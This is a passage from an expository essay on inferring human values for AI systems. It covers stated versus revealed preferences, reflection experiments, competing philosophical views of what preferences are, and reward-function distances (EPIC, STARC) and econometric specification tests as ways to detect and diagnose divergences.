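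Students who changed an answer said in 45.7% of cases that they had made a mistake the first time, and in 38.4% that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take both reasons as signs that students had come to understand their preferences better. The second reason could also mean that the procedure created the preferences it was supposed to uncover. A modest improvement in consistency is some evidence against this. Students' choices matched across the two sessions 72.2% of the time after reflection, compared with 68.1% before it.

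Later experiments cast doubt on how general these results are. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data rule by rule. They found that people corrected violations of a genuine rule significantly more often than violations of its opposite for only two of the six rules, the one about unchosen options and the one about A, B and C. Some of the other comparisons had very little data, so a real difference could have gone unnoticed. Bayle and colleagues then repeated the experiment online with 451 new participants, using only the rule about unchosen options. Those who had adopted and broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, against 7% for the opposite rule. In the original laboratory data, the figures were 71% and 17%.

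Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, found that most clear-cut violations of the rules were deliberate. They left out the control rules, which might make the genuine rules look good by comparison, and used lotteries in which people might have a reason to break a rule. In one pair, both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30, but the first offers a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so the first has better odds. But the same random number decides both, and there is a 20% chance that the first pays nothing when the second would have paid €30. Someone who would bitterly regret that might sensibly choose the second.

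Of the 948 cases in the main analysis (237 people, four rules each), about a quarter were violations with a clear interpretation. In roughly 70% of these, the person kept breaking the rule after a chance to revise and ended up rejecting it. The rest were mistakes that the person corrected. These results differ from Nielsen and Rehbeck's partly because Nielsen and Rehbeck counted only people who had adopted the rule in the first place. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their own data in the same way, the share of deliberate violations fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule. For the rule about A, B and C, it fell from 73% to 43%.

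In all these experiments, participants reflected for only a few minutes on any one choice. They learned that some of their choices conflicted, but they learned no new facts about the world. Benjamin and colleagues assume that choices made under somewhat better conditions are closer to the ones a person would make under ideal conditions, and accept that this may be false. Nobody has observed full idealisation, so nobody knows how much its results would differ from people's present choices. Yudkowsky's example of the far-future cheesecake lovers involves a much larger departure from present choices than any experiment has covered.

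### How the questionnaire changes the measured gap

The size of a gap also depends on which answers researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) showed this with language models. Anyone who surveys people has to make the same choice, though the paper's figures are not evidence about what people value.

The researchers tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They measured stated preferences by asking each model which of two values it ranked higher, and revealed preferences by giving it 3,000 dilemmas and recording which values its chosen actions served. Each method produced a ranking of the 16 values. The researchers compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

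When the models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions. The researchers left these neutral answers out, so the ranking used only comparisons where the model had a firm preference. When the models could be neutral in the dilemmas as well, many of them did so most of the time. That left too few decisive choices for a stable ranking, and for many models the correlation dropped to around zero or below.

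A forced choice can make two methods appear to disagree about a preference that a person hardly has. If Alice is almost indifferent between toast and pasta, a survey without a neutral option may record toast, and she may then have pasta for lunch. One way to tell firm answers from doubtful ones is to ask people how certain they are, which helps to reduce hypothetical bias. However, leaving out every doubtful answer may limit the data to easy questions.

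### Size, direction and predictability

These results cannot be combined into a single figure for how often two methods will disagree, because a ratio of prices, a difference in standard deviations and a share of revised choices have no common scale. Some experiments were also designed to produce conflicts. Nielsen and Rehbeck, for example, picked lotteries that had led people to break the rules in earlier studies, so their rates of violation are a poor guide to everyday life. The studies do show that divergence can be large on ordinary questions about money and media, even when no AI has changed people's circumstances in the way Armstrong feared.

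The direction of the bias is clearest for payments, where people usually overstate how much they would pay. But when researchers ask how much money people would accept to give something up, the bias is often absent. *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept* (2021) covers 86 comparisons from 21 studies, most of which show no bias or a less severe one, and traces the impression of an extreme bias to a single study.

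Reflection has no such consistent direction. In the retirement experiment, students' revised investment choices were somewhat riskier. But when Benjamin and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates attitudes to risk from random error, they found no clear change in the average attitude, while the variance of the error fell by roughly 70%. If their model is right, reflection mostly removed noise, and an AI could have removed much of that noise by averaging over more choices.

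Some divergences are predictable enough to correct. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, found that warning people about overstatement works better where the overstatement is larger. The Ohio State release mentions plans for an app that would estimate the bias from the type of study, the participants and the good. Milli tried something similar with behavioural data from millions of Twitter users. Milli assumed that one explicit signal, such as a click on "don't show me this", reliably indicates what a user values, and used it to estimate how much likes, replies and other behaviour reveal about those values.

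Predictions for individuals are harder. Knowing that someone had adopted a rule, for instance, did not help to predict whether they would follow it.

An AI can allow for a predictable gap before it treats a divergence as a warning. If people typically say they would pay twice what they do pay, there is little cause for concern when a shopper says £20 and pays £10, but there is when the shopper says £20 and pays £2. The right correction depends on the good and on how the question was asked, so a figure borrowed from another setting could create false alarms or hide real errors. Such a correction would not reveal a mistake that affects the statement and the payment equally.

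## Whether a divergence is an error or a real conflict of values

Correcting a predictable gap, for example by scaling down what people say they would pay, makes sense only if there is a right figure to correct towards. Comparing methods similarly assumes that they all measure the same thing. If they don't, there may be no faulty method for an AI to find.

Whether the assumption holds depends on what counts as a person's values. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have defended at least four answers, and three cases show how they differ.

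Smokers who want to quit are one example. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) cites US survey figures showing that 70% of smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for a day or more in the previous year but failed to give up. A method that learns from behaviour will infer that these people prefer to smoke. Most of us would say their statements are the better guide.

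Another example is Huckleberry Finn, in Mark Twain's novel. Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery, and he has grown up believing that this is stealing from Jim's owner. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but when he meets two men hunting runaway slaves, he lies to protect Jim. Huck has done wrong by his own stated principles, but most readers think the act was better than the principles.

In the last case, a person torn between career and family says that family comes first but works late four nights a week. It is hard to call either the statement or the behaviour a mistake.

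### True preferences and imperfect instruments

Beshears and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain what a person does, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. The two often coincide, as when a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla because she likes chocolate more. But a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares may be confused about risk, since workers in surveys rate such shares as safer, on average, than a diversified fund. On this view, people have real preferences, and behaviour and statements each measure them imperfectly in their own way, so a divergence means that at least one measurement is wrong.

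People who hold this view can also say when choices are likely to be a poor guide. Beshears and colleagues list five such circumstances: when people accept a default, when the decision is complex, when they have little experience of it, when someone is marketing to them, and when costs and benefits fall at different times. Defaults can have a very large effect. At four companies that changed their retirement plans, between 25% and 43% of employees joined within six months of being hired when they had to sign up themselves, compared with between 86% and 96% when the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. The change in enrollment method is unlikely to have changed the employees' interests.

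The smoker's plans and actions may differ because the drawbacks of quitting come before the benefits. In one model of this problem, a person counts everything after the present at half its value. Suppose, borrowing the numbers that Beshears and colleagues use for investments, that quitting is worth −4 on the day and +6 later. On Sunday, the smoker considers quitting on Monday and halves both figures, for a total of −2 + 3 = 1. On Monday, only the benefit is halved, so the total is −4 + 3 = −1. The smoker therefore sincerely plans to quit but doesn't when the day comes. A method that learns from plans and one that learns from actions would each be accurate about what it measures. Concluding that the plan reflects the smoker's real interests requires a normative assumption, such as that a benefit does not matter less merely because it comes later.

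Beshears and colleagues argue that no single measure is good enough and recommend using several together. These include what people choose when there is no default, what they choose after long experience, what they say, and what well-informed people choose or advise. New credit card holders, for example, pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, which suggests that most of the early fees were mistakes. They would let governments offer non-binding advice when the measures tend to agree, but would have governments withdraw when the measures conflict. This rule still allows advice that goes against what people currently do. They say the US Pension Protection Act of 2006, for instance, drew on many measures that agreed with one another but differed from how households actually saved.

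On this view, an AI should find the faulty method and correct it. In the smoker's case, that means giving less weight to behaviour driven by a craving. But Huck's data look much like the smoker's. Both say one thing and do another, and both have tried to act on what they say and failed. Regret does not distinguish them either, because Huck feels guilty after protecting Jim (and reckons he would have felt just as bad if he had given him up). An AI that had learned from smokers to trust statements over actions would help to return Jim to slavery. Readers side with Huck's act largely because they know that slavery is wrong, which is not evidence about what Huck values. An observer's own values can therefore affect which method they blame.

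Some economists doubt that people have true preferences for these methods to measure. Infante and colleagues object that the search for true preferences treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In *Debiasing or regularisation?*, Sugden (2022) imagines that you unexpectedly win a choice between €100 for certain and an even chance of €250 or nothing. If you think of both options as gains, you may be drawn to the gamble. If you think of the €100 as already yours, the gamble means risking it to win another €150, and you may prefer to keep it. Neither way of thinking is incorrect, so Sugden considers it a mistake to ask which preference is true and which is biased. Standard theories of rational choice do not help, because they require only that a person's preferences be consistent, and many different sets of preferences meet that requirement. Someone who sees the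 inconsistency in their own choices may reasonably reply that they have no firm preference and nothing to reconsider.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the search for true preferences by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An economist can use the structural standard to correct someone's preferences without claiming that a perfect reasoner is hidden inside that person. This answers the objection about an inner reasoner, but not Sugden's point that attitudes can fit together in more than one way.

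Sugden finds a more modest aim, which he calls regularisation, in a 2001 proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker. A health service wants to respect citizens' preferences when it decides which treatments to fund, but people's answers about how bad an illness would be depend on how the question is asked. Bleichrodt and his co-authors fit a model in which losses weigh more heavily than gains, then remove that extra weight and use what is left. On Sugden's reading, a planner who does this need not claim to have uncovered what citizens really prefer. The planner has built a consistent measure, which public decisions need, and is responsible for the judgements that went into it.

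### Preferences that people construct

Armstrong's 2019 research agenda takes a similar approach to a whole person's values. He regards human preferences as changeable, open to manipulation, contradictory and incomplete. His procedure collects a person's partial preferences, weights each by its strength, extends them to new situations and adds them up. Preferences about preferences then adjust the weights, so the smoker's wish to be free of the craving would reduce the weight on smoking. These higher-level preferences don't always override the others. Armstrong says that a vague desire to meet some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person. This nearly describes Huck, but his conscience troubles him more than a vague desire would, so the result would depend on how the AI weighed his conscience against his friendship.

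One reply to the agenda went further, arguing that a human being is a cluster of atoms and has preferences only under some simplified description. Once designers have chosen that description and a procedure for extracting values from it, there are no further "actual preferences" against which the AI could check its answer. The AI can only do its best to model people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong answered that this was one reason he wrote of synthesising a person's values rather than learning them.

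Some answers are still wrong. People have plenty of partial preferences about everyday questions, and a method that overlooked the smoker's fear of cancer would be wrong on any reasonable synthesis. Unfamiliar questions are harder. The discussion under *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* gives the example of wanting to be healthy. With more advanced technology, someone who cares about health in the abstract might happily become a cyborg, while someone who cares about keeping their present body would refuse. Today both eat well and see a doctor, and a person who has never considered the matter may not belong to either group. If one method infers "yes" from that person's behaviour and another infers "no" from their statements, neither inference is an error, because the person has not yet answered the question.

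The same experimental result can be seen as an error or as a sign that people construct their preferences when asked. In well-known studies by Slovic and Lichtenstein, people chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had rejected. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (2025) treats such reversals as a clear bias, because one option cannot be both better and worse than another by the same standard. Someone who thinks each question led people to construct a new preference can accept this logic and still deny that either answer misreported a preference, because none existed beforehand.

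An AI that meets an unanswered question can ask the person. A participant in the discussion of Armstrong's agenda proposed that the AI generate every reasonable way of extending someone's values, find examples on which these disagree, and ask the person about them until few possibilities remain. Another participant doubted that the answers would be reliable, because people contradict themselves about far-off situations, have too little time to think them through, and may answer to protect their self-image. Armstrong adds that asking can create a preference where there was none. He would therefore restrict the AI to questions that disturb the person's thinking as little as possible, and would give less weight to preferences about extreme situations. Even so, a first answer to a new question is at least partly a decision, and the AI may have influenced it by how it asked.

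### Several values in one person

A person may still be torn between career and family after thinking about the choice for years. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people hold distinct values and sometimes have no common scale on which to compare them. Its example is someone who must either stay in a democratic country, where they face a severe risk of poverty, or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. Such a person may have a preferential gap, meaning that they neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good. An extra £100 a year in one country would settle the choice for someone who was indifferent, but it probably wouldn't for someone with a preferential gap.

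Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model a decision in three stages, which they call Evaluate, Commensurate and Decide. The person judges the options by each value separately, weighs these judgements against one another as far as they can, and then acts on the resulting ranking, which may be incomplete. The weighing depends on context, which could explain how a statement and an action conflict when neither is mistaken. For example, a person may weigh career and family differently when facing a deadline at the office than when sitting at the dinner table.

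Suppose, with invented numbers, that the person can accept a promotion, which scores 8 for career and 3 for family, or go part-time, which scores 4 and 7. A method that learns from their late nights at work gives career a weight of 0.7 and family 0.3, so the promotion totals 6.5 and part-time work 4.9. A method that learns from their statements reverses the weights and gets 4.5 and 6.1. Changing either method to match the other would leave the AI with a one-sided view of what the person values. If the AI keeps the career and family scores separate, it can still reject a third job that scores 3 and 2, because the other two options score higher on both. It cannot rank the promotion against part-time work, and should leave that choice to the person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend representations of this kind, such as a reward function that gives a list of numbers instead of one, because they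 make hard choices explicit.

Taken too far, this view would prevent any divergence from counting against a value model, because every divergence might be a conflict between values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, however, accept that people make systematic mistakes, many of which they attribute to limited time and mental effort. They would give more weight to choices a person has deliberated over for longer.

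They also want AI systems to model the reasons people act on, which offers a way to distinguish Huck from the smoker. Huck protects Jim because Jim has been kind to him and calls him his best friend, so the act expresses loyalty and affection, which are values in their own right. Many smokers could not give a reason for the next cigarette that they themselves would defend. But a smoker who says that cigarettes are one of the few pleasures left in life is in much the same position as the person torn between career and family, and an AI that treated the smoking as a simple error would overlook something the smoker values.

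### The authority of reflection

The obvious candidate to choose between the promotion and part-time work is the same person after more thought. Defenders of idealisation hold that what a person would conclude after thorough reflection should take precedence over what they do and say now. Wei Dai made this argument when defending Christiano's long reflection against Armstrong. He asked how anyone could expect to do better if the idealised people's conclusion were not linked to the right answer.

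Armstrong objected that he could already name ways for the process to fail. Another participant answered that the idealised people could name them too. They could isolate parts of the process and inspect these from outside, so they could avoid any fault that anyone could foresee. Armstrong called this an almost fully general argument for leaving every problem to wiser versions of ourselves. He had thought of some of the faults himself and did not trust idealised strangers to do the same, or to do it before the process had altered them. He also thought that people today understand the pressures on themselves better than they understand the pressures on their simulated successors. A further participant suggested that the reflection needs only a good enough set of starting considerations, not a complete theory of values. Armstrong agreed, but how much to settle in advance remained in dispute.

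Yudkowsky names two ways that reflection can fail to produce a single answer, spread and muddle. Spread means that the extrapolated wish is unpredictable, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle means that the wish contradicts itself, as when someone would not want a banana if given one but would complain without one. The person torn between career and family may be muddled in this sense. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a similar case, in which you know that you will prefer to be unmarried if you marry, and married if you don't. Learning more facts would not resolve this, because you already know how you would feel either way.

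Where there is a lot of spread, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. If spread and muddle together become too great, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, instead of guessing. He also thinks that as spread and muddle increase, the case for doing something should weaken much faster than the case for preventing something. In his example, the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists.

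Reflection supports the smoker's statement, and the smoker already agrees with the result. Huck is a harder case because he reflects and concludes that he is wicked. Late in the novel he writes a letter that would return Jim to his owner, then tears it up and accepts that he will go to hell. Yudkowsky proposes, in part, to extrapolate people's wish to be better. In his example, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified by the idea if his hatred faded. Extrapolating Huck's wish to be better could go badly wrong, because by the standards he was taught, a better Huck would send the letter. Reflection would support tearing up the letter only if it also led him to reject those standards, so the result depends on which corrections the designers include.

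Philosophers have raised related problems for ideal adviser theories, on which something is good for you if a fully informed and rational version of you would advise you to pursue it. In an article on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author go through four objections by the philosopher David Sobel:

- People's outlooks change, so a person would have many ideal advisers, at different times, who might disagree.
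- Some lives can be judged only by living them, and living one may bias a person's view of the others. The adviser would have to live each life, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end, when they might no longer be able to judge each life fairly.
- This process might drive the adviser insane.
- An adviser used to a perfect existence might decide that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

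In response, the article proposes simulating many versions of the person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and having some of them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. The parliament could combine conflicting advice without requiring amnesia, although no member could compare all the possible lives. It does not answer the last objection, and its members might struggle to agree if they had changed a great deal. *CEV*, a post about humanity's extrapolated wishes, argues that coherence becomes harder to achieve the further one extrapolates.

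crazy88 and the co-author also separate two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that the reflective verdict makes something good for a person, and the other is that it helps an AI find out what is good for them, with reasonable accuracy. They attribute only the second to Yudkowsky, and a method of finding out can survive objections that would sink a definition. Yudkowsky's comment on the article also stresses what an AI can use. Telling a chess program to make "good moves" is no help until someone specifies a good move in terms that the program could in principle compute, and he wants an equally usable account of what it means to help someone.

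If reflection discovers what is good, it is one more instrument, perhaps the best, and it may be at fault when it disagrees with the others. If reflection makes things good, it cannot be wrong, but then it is unclear why it should need ideal conditions. The philosopher David Enoch compares this to reading a watch. We check the batteries because the time does not depend on the watch, and if it did, any reading would be correct. In *Against Utilitarianism*, he makes clear that most philosophers who appeal to idealisation mean that the idealised response makes something valuable, so the problem applies to them. Theories that link welfare to informed preferences still have defenders. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) offers a qualified defence against the most influential objections from economics and the philosophy of science.

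### What is left of the diagnostic

Each view supports a different version of the claim that divergence is a sign of error:

| View | What the AI should do | What a confident divergence shows |
|---|---|---|
| People have true preferences | Find the faulty method and correct it | At least one method is wrong |
| People construct preferences | Ask, with as little influence as possible | On a familiar question, probably an error; on an unfamiliar one, perhaps only that the person has no answer yet |
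| People hold several values | Keep the values separate and leave hard trade-offs to the person | Either a method is wrong, or no single scale can represent the person's values |
| Reflection has authority | Defer to reflection, and hold back where it gives no stable answer | Any method that contradicts a stable reflective verdict is wrong; if reflection is unstable, the question is open |

A divergence proves that some method has misread the person only if true preferences exist or reflection would lead to a stable verdict. If people hold several values that they cannot put on one scale, two methods that disagree may both have detected real values, and the mistake may lie in the form of the value model. Whichever view is right, when confident methods contradict each other, an AI should not treat any one of their answers as the person's settled wish without further grounds.

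An AI can treat some divergences as errors and others as real conflicts of values. In the revision experiments, people corrected some of their conflicting choices and stood by others, as one would expect if both kinds exist. An AI could therefore show people the conflict and ask whether they see a mistake. The smoker would probably say that the smoking is the mistake, and the person torn between career and family might see no mistake. But Huck, shown the conflict between his principles and his act, would say that he should have handed Jim over.

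## Measuring a divergence and tracing it to a faulty assumption

Before an AI asks someone about a conflict between two value models, it has to establish that the conflict exists. Two models can contain very different numbers and still recommend the same actions, and if their recommendations do differ, the cause may be chance variation in small samples. If the AI can rule out both explanations, it has to find the assumption that caused the divergence. Machine-learning researchers have developed ways to measure how far apart two reward functions are, and econometricians have worked for decades on tests of whether a gap between two estimates is larger than chance would produce.

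### When two value models really differ

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that subtracting one reward function's scores from another's can overstate or understate how much the two differ. A change of scale alone affects no decision but can produce a huge numerical difference. If all the scores are tiny, reversing their signs reverses every decision, even though the numerical difference is almost zero.

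A less obvious kind of change is also harmless. When an AI takes many steps to reach a goal, one reward function may pay it only on arrival, while another also pays it for progress. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified a kind of progress payment that never changes the best behaviour, known as potential-based shaping. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

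γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The discount rate γ is a number, usually just below 1, by which the AI multiplies a reward for each step of delay.

Suppose a robot is carrying coffee to a desk three steps away, the potential of each position is minus the number of steps left, and γ is 1. Each step towards the desk earns an extra point and each step away loses one. If the robot moves away and comes back, the gains and losses cancel. Every route to the desk therefore earns exactly three extra points in total, so the extra points cannot change which route is best.

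A value-inference method that learns from encouragement during a task will probably reward progress, while one that learns from ratings of the finished job may not. Treating that difference as a divergence would raise a false alarm.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance that ignores both scaling and shaping. They call it EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It begins by converting each reward function R to a standard form:

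C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

E stands for the average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and a randomly drawn action A. Raising the potential of s lowers the reward for leaving s by some amount. It also lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, and because the formula subtracts that average, the two effects cancel. The other terms remove the potential of s′ and any constant in the same way. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a range of possible moves and converts it to a distance:

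D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 if the reward functions differ only in scale and shaping, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

Alice's choice of flight, an example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, shows what such a distance can detect. Booking a flight is a single decision, so shaping doesn't matter and the correlation between the scores is enough to measure the distance. The table's column headings give the weight on a dollar, then the weight on an hour. The $2 flight takes 5 hours, so with the weights from her statement it scores −1 × 2 − 9 × 5 = −47.

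| Flight | Statement: −1 and −9 | Past bookings: −9 and −1 | Equal weights: −1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 (best) | −10 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −7 (best) |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −8 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 (best) | −82 | −10 |

The scores from her statement and from her bookings have a correlation of −0.87, which gives a distance of 0.97, close to the maximum. The model with equal weights lies between them, at a distance of 0.64 from the statement and 0.58 from the bookings.

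Only the ratio of the two weights affects the choice. If w is the number of dollars Alice would pay to save an hour, the best flight is the one with the lowest value of price + w × hours. The $1 flight wins if w is below 0.25, the $2 flight if w is between 0.25 and 1.33, the $6 flight if w is between 1.33 and 3, and the $9 flight if w is above 3. Two methods that put w at 4 and 9 would therefore both book the $9 flight, and the distance between their models is only 0.04. But if the airline adds a half-hour flight for $12, only the method with w at 9 will switch to it.

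Comparing what an AI does with each value model can miss differences between the models. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an AI that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The AI correctly goes to A while A is available, but once it isn't, the AI goes to C, the user's least favourite. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider a robot that learns to bake in one kitchen. Two reward functions that produce the same behaviour there are interchangeable unless the robot may move to another kitchen.

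Gleave and colleagues illustrate both cases in a world of nine squares. Two reward functions called Sparse and Dense look unrelated, but one is a rescaled and shaped version of the other, so the EPIC distance between them is 0. Two others, Path and Cliff, have the same best route as long as every move works as intended. If the ground is slippery, the best route under Cliff incurs a penalty of 1 to stay away from a drop that carries a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between Path and Cliff is 0.27.

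EPIC ignores how the environment works, which is useful if the environment may change. STARC, a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues proposed, takes it into account. A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all possible policies (rules for what to do in each situation) in the same order. Regret is how much worse an AI does by one reward function when it follows the other. By Alice's stated weights, for example, the best and worst flights are 64 points apart, so booking the $1 flight incurs the greatest possible regret and booking the $6 flight incurs about 9% of it. Skalse and colleagues proved that a small STARC distance guarantees a small worst-case regret, and that a large one guarantees that some choice between policies carries a large regret. EPIC also has a regret bound, but they proved that it does not limit regret as a share of the gap between the best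 and worst policies in a given environment.

They also compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments. EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778, while the STARC distance closest to it in design had a correlation of 0.856. STARC is the better measure of whether a divergence matters in a particular environment if the AI knows it will be working there. To assess a divergence in the kind of transformed world that worried Armstrong, the AI would have to compute STARC for that world or use a measure such as EPIC that does not depend on one environment.

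Neither distance is easy to estimate well, because the result depends on which situations the comparison covers. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a deliberately troublesome reward function. It matched the true reward everywhere except at one remote spot, where it offered more than the real goal did. The distance was 0.00005 when measured on moves from an expert's routes, which never went near that spot, but 0.397 on a mixture of expert and random moves. An AI trained on the faulty reward did about as badly as those trained on the worst rewards in the experiment. Two methods could likewise appear to agree because nobody compared them on the questions where they differ.

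Estimates can also be too high. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped version of itself. The real distance was 0, but the estimate was 0.90 because all the noise in the calculation pushed it upwards. An alarm with a fixed threshold could therefore go off constantly. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, at 1.26 for a similar reward, 1.38 for a random one and 1.71 for the exact opposite. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC also introduces error by evaluating learned rewards in situations outside their training data, where their scores are inaccurate. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the case in which an AI has observed only a few of the possible moves.

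### Whether a gap could be chance

A distance shows how far apart two value models are, but each model is an estimate from limited data, and two sound methods will rarely give identical answers. Economists have the same problem when they fit models to data. Hausman (1976), in *Specification Tests in Econometrics*, proposed comparing two estimates that should agree if a particular assumption is true. One of them, b₀, relies on the assumption and is the most precise estimate available if it holds. The other, b₁, is less precise but remains right on average even if the assumption is false. For a single parameter, the test statistic is

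m = (b₁ − b₀)² / (V₁ − V₀)

where V₁ and V₀ are the variances of the two estimates, that is, the squares of their standard errors. With several parameters the gap is a list of numbers q, its variance V(q) is a matrix, and the statistic is q′V(q)⁻¹q. If the assumption is true and the sample is large, m for a single parameter exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

Hausman proved that the variance of the gap is the difference between the variances of the two estimates, so it can be calculated without knowing the correlation between them, even though both usually come from the same data. If b₀ were correlated with the gap, adding or subtracting a little of the gap would make b₀ more precise, which is impossible because b₀ is already as precise as an estimate can be.

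Take the hungry shopper again, who gives healthiness a weight of 2 but buys crisps 60% of the time. Suppose the AI has records of 100 purchases, 40 of them fruit, and it knows that the shopper made 20 of the purchases straight after a meal. Of those 20, 15 were fruit. The estimate b₀ uses all 100 purchases and assumes that hunger makes no difference, while b₁ uses only the 20. Under the noisily rational model with β at 1, the weight on healthiness is 1 + ln(fruit/crisps), and its variance is about 1/fruit + 1/crisps. This gives

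b₀ = 1 + ln(40/60) = 0.59, with V₀ = 1/40 + 1/60 = 0.042

b₁ = 1 + ln(15/5) = 2.10, with V₁ = 1/15 + 1/5 = 0.267

m = (2.10 − 0.59)² / (0.267 − 0.042) ≈ 10

Chance alone would produce a value this large about once in 650 tries, so the AI has good reason to reject the assumption about hunger. With a fifth as many purchases in the same proportions (8 fruit out of 20, and 3 out of 4 after meals), both estimates would be unchanged, but m would be only 2, and chance would produce a value that large roughly one time in six.

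A low value of m is therefore reassuring only if the test could have detected a serious error. Hausman distinguishes a small gap with a small standard error, which is little evidence against the assumption, from a gap with a standard error so large that the test has no power. An AI that compares two methods on only four purchases learns almost nothing from finding no significant divergence.

The test also requires knowing that b₁ stays reliable if the suspected fault is present. If the shopper eats with health-conscious colleagues and then goes to the shop with them, the purchases after meals may reflect the colleagues' influence more than the shopper's own values. People who infer values seldom have a method they can trust this much. *Hausman Tests*, an encyclopedia article, describes how the econometrician Halbert White extended the approach to pairs of estimates that may both be wrong.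 Such a test can still detect a false assumption if the assumption makes the two estimates differ, but a significant result is no longer a reason to keep one estimate over the other.

With more sources than the AI needs to determine a weight, it can check them all for consistency at once. This is the idea of the Sargan–Hansen test, which Denis Sargan proposed in 1958 and Lars Peter Hansen generalised in 1982. One source is enough to estimate how many dollars Alice would pay to save an hour. Every further source adds what econometricians call an overidentifying restriction, a condition that the same number should also satisfy. If the sources have independent errors, the statistic takes a simple form:

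J = Σ (bᵢ − b̄)² / Vᵢ

Each bᵢ is the estimate from one source, Vᵢ is its variance, and b̄ is the average of the estimates, with more weight on the more precise ones. One compares J with a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of sources minus the number of parameters.

Suppose we estimate the value Alice places on an hour as $1.00 from her statements, $1.20 from her bookings and $3.00 from her ratings of past trips, each with a standard error of $0.40. The average is $1.73 and J is 15.2. With three sources and one parameter there are two degrees of freedom, and J would exceed 5.99 by chance only 5% of the time, so the sources are inconsistent.

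Now suppose an hour is really worth $1.00 to Alice, but the three sources give $3.20, $3.40 and $3.60 because all the data come from business trips her employer paid for. J is 0.5, so the test detects no problem, and the AI would book the $9 flight when Alice would be better off with the $2 one. The test measures only whether the sources agree with one another, so it can miss a bias they share.

Parente and Santos Silva (2012), in *A cautionary note on tests of overidentifying restrictions*, concluded that these tests give little information about whether the underlying assumptions are valid. *A note on the (in)consistency of the test of overidentifying restrictions* (2012) described false models that the test does not reliably reject even with unlimited data. Kiviet (2015), in *Discriminating between (in)valid external instruments and (in)valid exclusion restrictions*, replied that the fault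 lies with users who expect too much. Three sources and one unknown leave only two conditions that can be tested. Someone has to assume that at least one source, or one combination of sources, is sound, and no statistic can check that assumption.

A user who is willing to name trusted sources can check a doubtful one with what Kiviet calls an incremental test. The test computes J for the trusted sources alone, then with the doubtful source included, and checks whether the increase exceeds a threshold. If the user trusts Alice's statements and bookings, the test starts from a J of 0.1. Adding the ratings raises J by 15.0, far above the threshold of 3.84 for one additional source, so the ratings look faulty. But if the user trusts only the ratings, the same figures make the statements and bookings look faulty, so the verdict depends on which sources the user decided to trust beforehand.

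Kiviet also proves that the same statistic can be used to test whether a source is valid, assuming the model includes everything relevant, or whether the model has left something out, assuming the sources are valid. For example, long cheap flights may also have cramped seats. If Alice rates them low partly because of legroom, and the value model has no feature for legroom, the model will attribute her discomfort to the length of the flights. Her ratings would then be accurate, and the fault would be in the model's list of features.

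An analyst who rejects the assumptions still does not know which number to use. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025), in *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, argue that when a model is wrong, different ways of weighting the same evidence estimate different things, so none is just a more precise version of another. They prove that, for a given standard error, the estimates an analyst can get by changing the weights form a range around the most precise estimate, and that the width of this range is proportional to the square root of J. In Alice's case, the most precise estimate is $1.73, with a standard error of $0.23. An analyst who accepts a standard error of $0.40 can get any answer from $0.46 to $3.00, although the lowest figures require a negative weight on her ratings. The $2 flight is best at some values in that range, and the $6 flight is best at others.

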